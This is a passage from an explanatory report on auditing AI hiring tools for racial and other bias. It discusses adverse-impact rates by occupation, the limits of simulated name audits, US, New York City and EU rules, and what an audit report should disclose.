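| Management | 0.873 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.834 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 8 | 25.0% |
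| Legal | 0.821 | 11 | 18.2% |
| Sales | 0.937 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Office support | 0.828 | 41 | 7.3% |

Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8, and it has just eight positions. In computing, one position in six had adverse impact, so the occupation alone doesn't explain the gap. The employer may matter more, because each employer's model was trained on data from its own staff. Kline and colleagues likewise found more variation between companies than between job titles. An auditor who calculates one gap per occupation, as in the 2024 audit, could miss these differences. With embeddings, the same model may serve every employer, but job descriptions differ, so an auditor can look for unusual gaps among jobs in the same occupation.

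These figures don't measure the same thing as a name audit, because the games contained no names. The researchers also couldn't tell how qualified the applicants were, so the gaps may include real differences in the measured traits. About 60% of applicants gave no race, which leaves some positions with too little data to test. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the size of a bias found in embeddings.

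A simulated audit could also follow named resumes across many jobs and count how many are never selected, because a small name effect matters more if the same applicants lose out everywhere. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data from 108 companies.

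### What a simulated audit can contribute under current rules

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which Mujtaba and Mahapatra define as intentional discrimination based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which they define as a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. A name audit doesn't establish either. It shows that a model responds to names, which doesn't prove that an employer intended to discriminate, and its selection rates come from artificial candidates instead of the employer's applicants. Even adverse impact among real applicants doesn't prove a violation, although it can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court.

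A simulation could be more useful for showing that an employer had a less discriminatory alternative. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell from past recommendations whether one existed, because they didn't know what other models pymetrics could have built. In a simulation, an evaluator can run two models on the same resumes and jobs, then compare their bias and how well they rank candidates by qualifications. If one model is equally accurate and less biased, the employer has a reason to switch to it, whatever the law requires.

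Federal enforcement has become less certain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, removed its guidance on AI in January 2025, and an executive order later that year put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. These changes do not repeal the Civil Rights Act, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells its members that they remain accountable for hiring decisions made with AI and that US law already requires analysis position by position.

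A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use, tests whether the vendor can be liable as well. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A name audit of public embedding models would provide little evidence on that question, because it tests different software and usually doesn't vary age.

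New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must use historical data from real use, and test data is allowed only when there is too little of it. A simulated audit might therefore support the launch of a new tool but can't replace the analysis of an established one. The official guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its example appears to merge all their positions, the same step that made the pymetrics gaps disappear. Wilson and Caliskan criticise an exemption for firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers, because the firms themselves judge whether they qualify. The experiments on human reviewers support that criticism.

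The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the duties for these systems would begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027, so employers should check whether the August date still applies. A simulated audit can help a developer identify risks before release, but it doesn't test the human oversight that the Act requires. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment in Italy and Germany, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

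### What an audit report should disclose

Wilson and Caliskan published the names, name counts and code from their 2024 audit, so outsiders could examine its weaknesses. The counts showed how unevenly the names were matched, and other researchers could check the racial results. Neither would have been possible if the audit had published only its 85.1% figure. If privacy prevents the release of resumes, an auditor can still publish the scores for each version, using ID numbers to identify the resumes.

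| What to disclose | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, instructions, text limits and any extra training | Whether the audit covers the system an employer uses |
| Each step of the real system, and which steps the audit included | Whether a later filter or reviewer could change the result |
| Names and other signals, with the reasons for choosing them | Whether age, class or rarity could explain a gap |
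| Source of resumes and jobs, and number in each occupation | Whether the sample supports claims about occupations |
| Candidate pool, cutoff and treatment of ties | Whether these choices created or hid a gap |
| Selection rates for each group and job, with intervals | The size, direction and certainty of each gap |
| Results of irrelevant changes and of a test of ranking quality | Whether the model is unstable or simply poor at screening |

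The report should also count failures. When the ManpowerGroup pipeline can't classify a candidate's age, disability or another characteristic, it substitutes a neutral value. This keeps the analysis running, but frequent substitutions could put candidates in the wrong group. The report should count a chat model's refusals too, separately for each group.

Readers need to know who set the pass marks, and when. Yashwant and colleagues present results against a strict research threshold and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers, and label the two clearly. If a company published only the relaxed version, a gap that gets a warning under the strict threshold could be reported as a pass. Their automatic report also combines the measures into one risk score, which can't show whether a problem lies in the ranking's stability or in its treatment of one group. The individual results should appear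 beside any such score.

The report should state who paid for the audit and what control they had over it. Bommasani and colleagues published the terms of their data agreement, under which pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. The researchers' access to the data ended in December 2025, and confidentiality rules protect the companies' information, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. An auditor working under similar limits should say which results others can reproduce and which they must take on trust.
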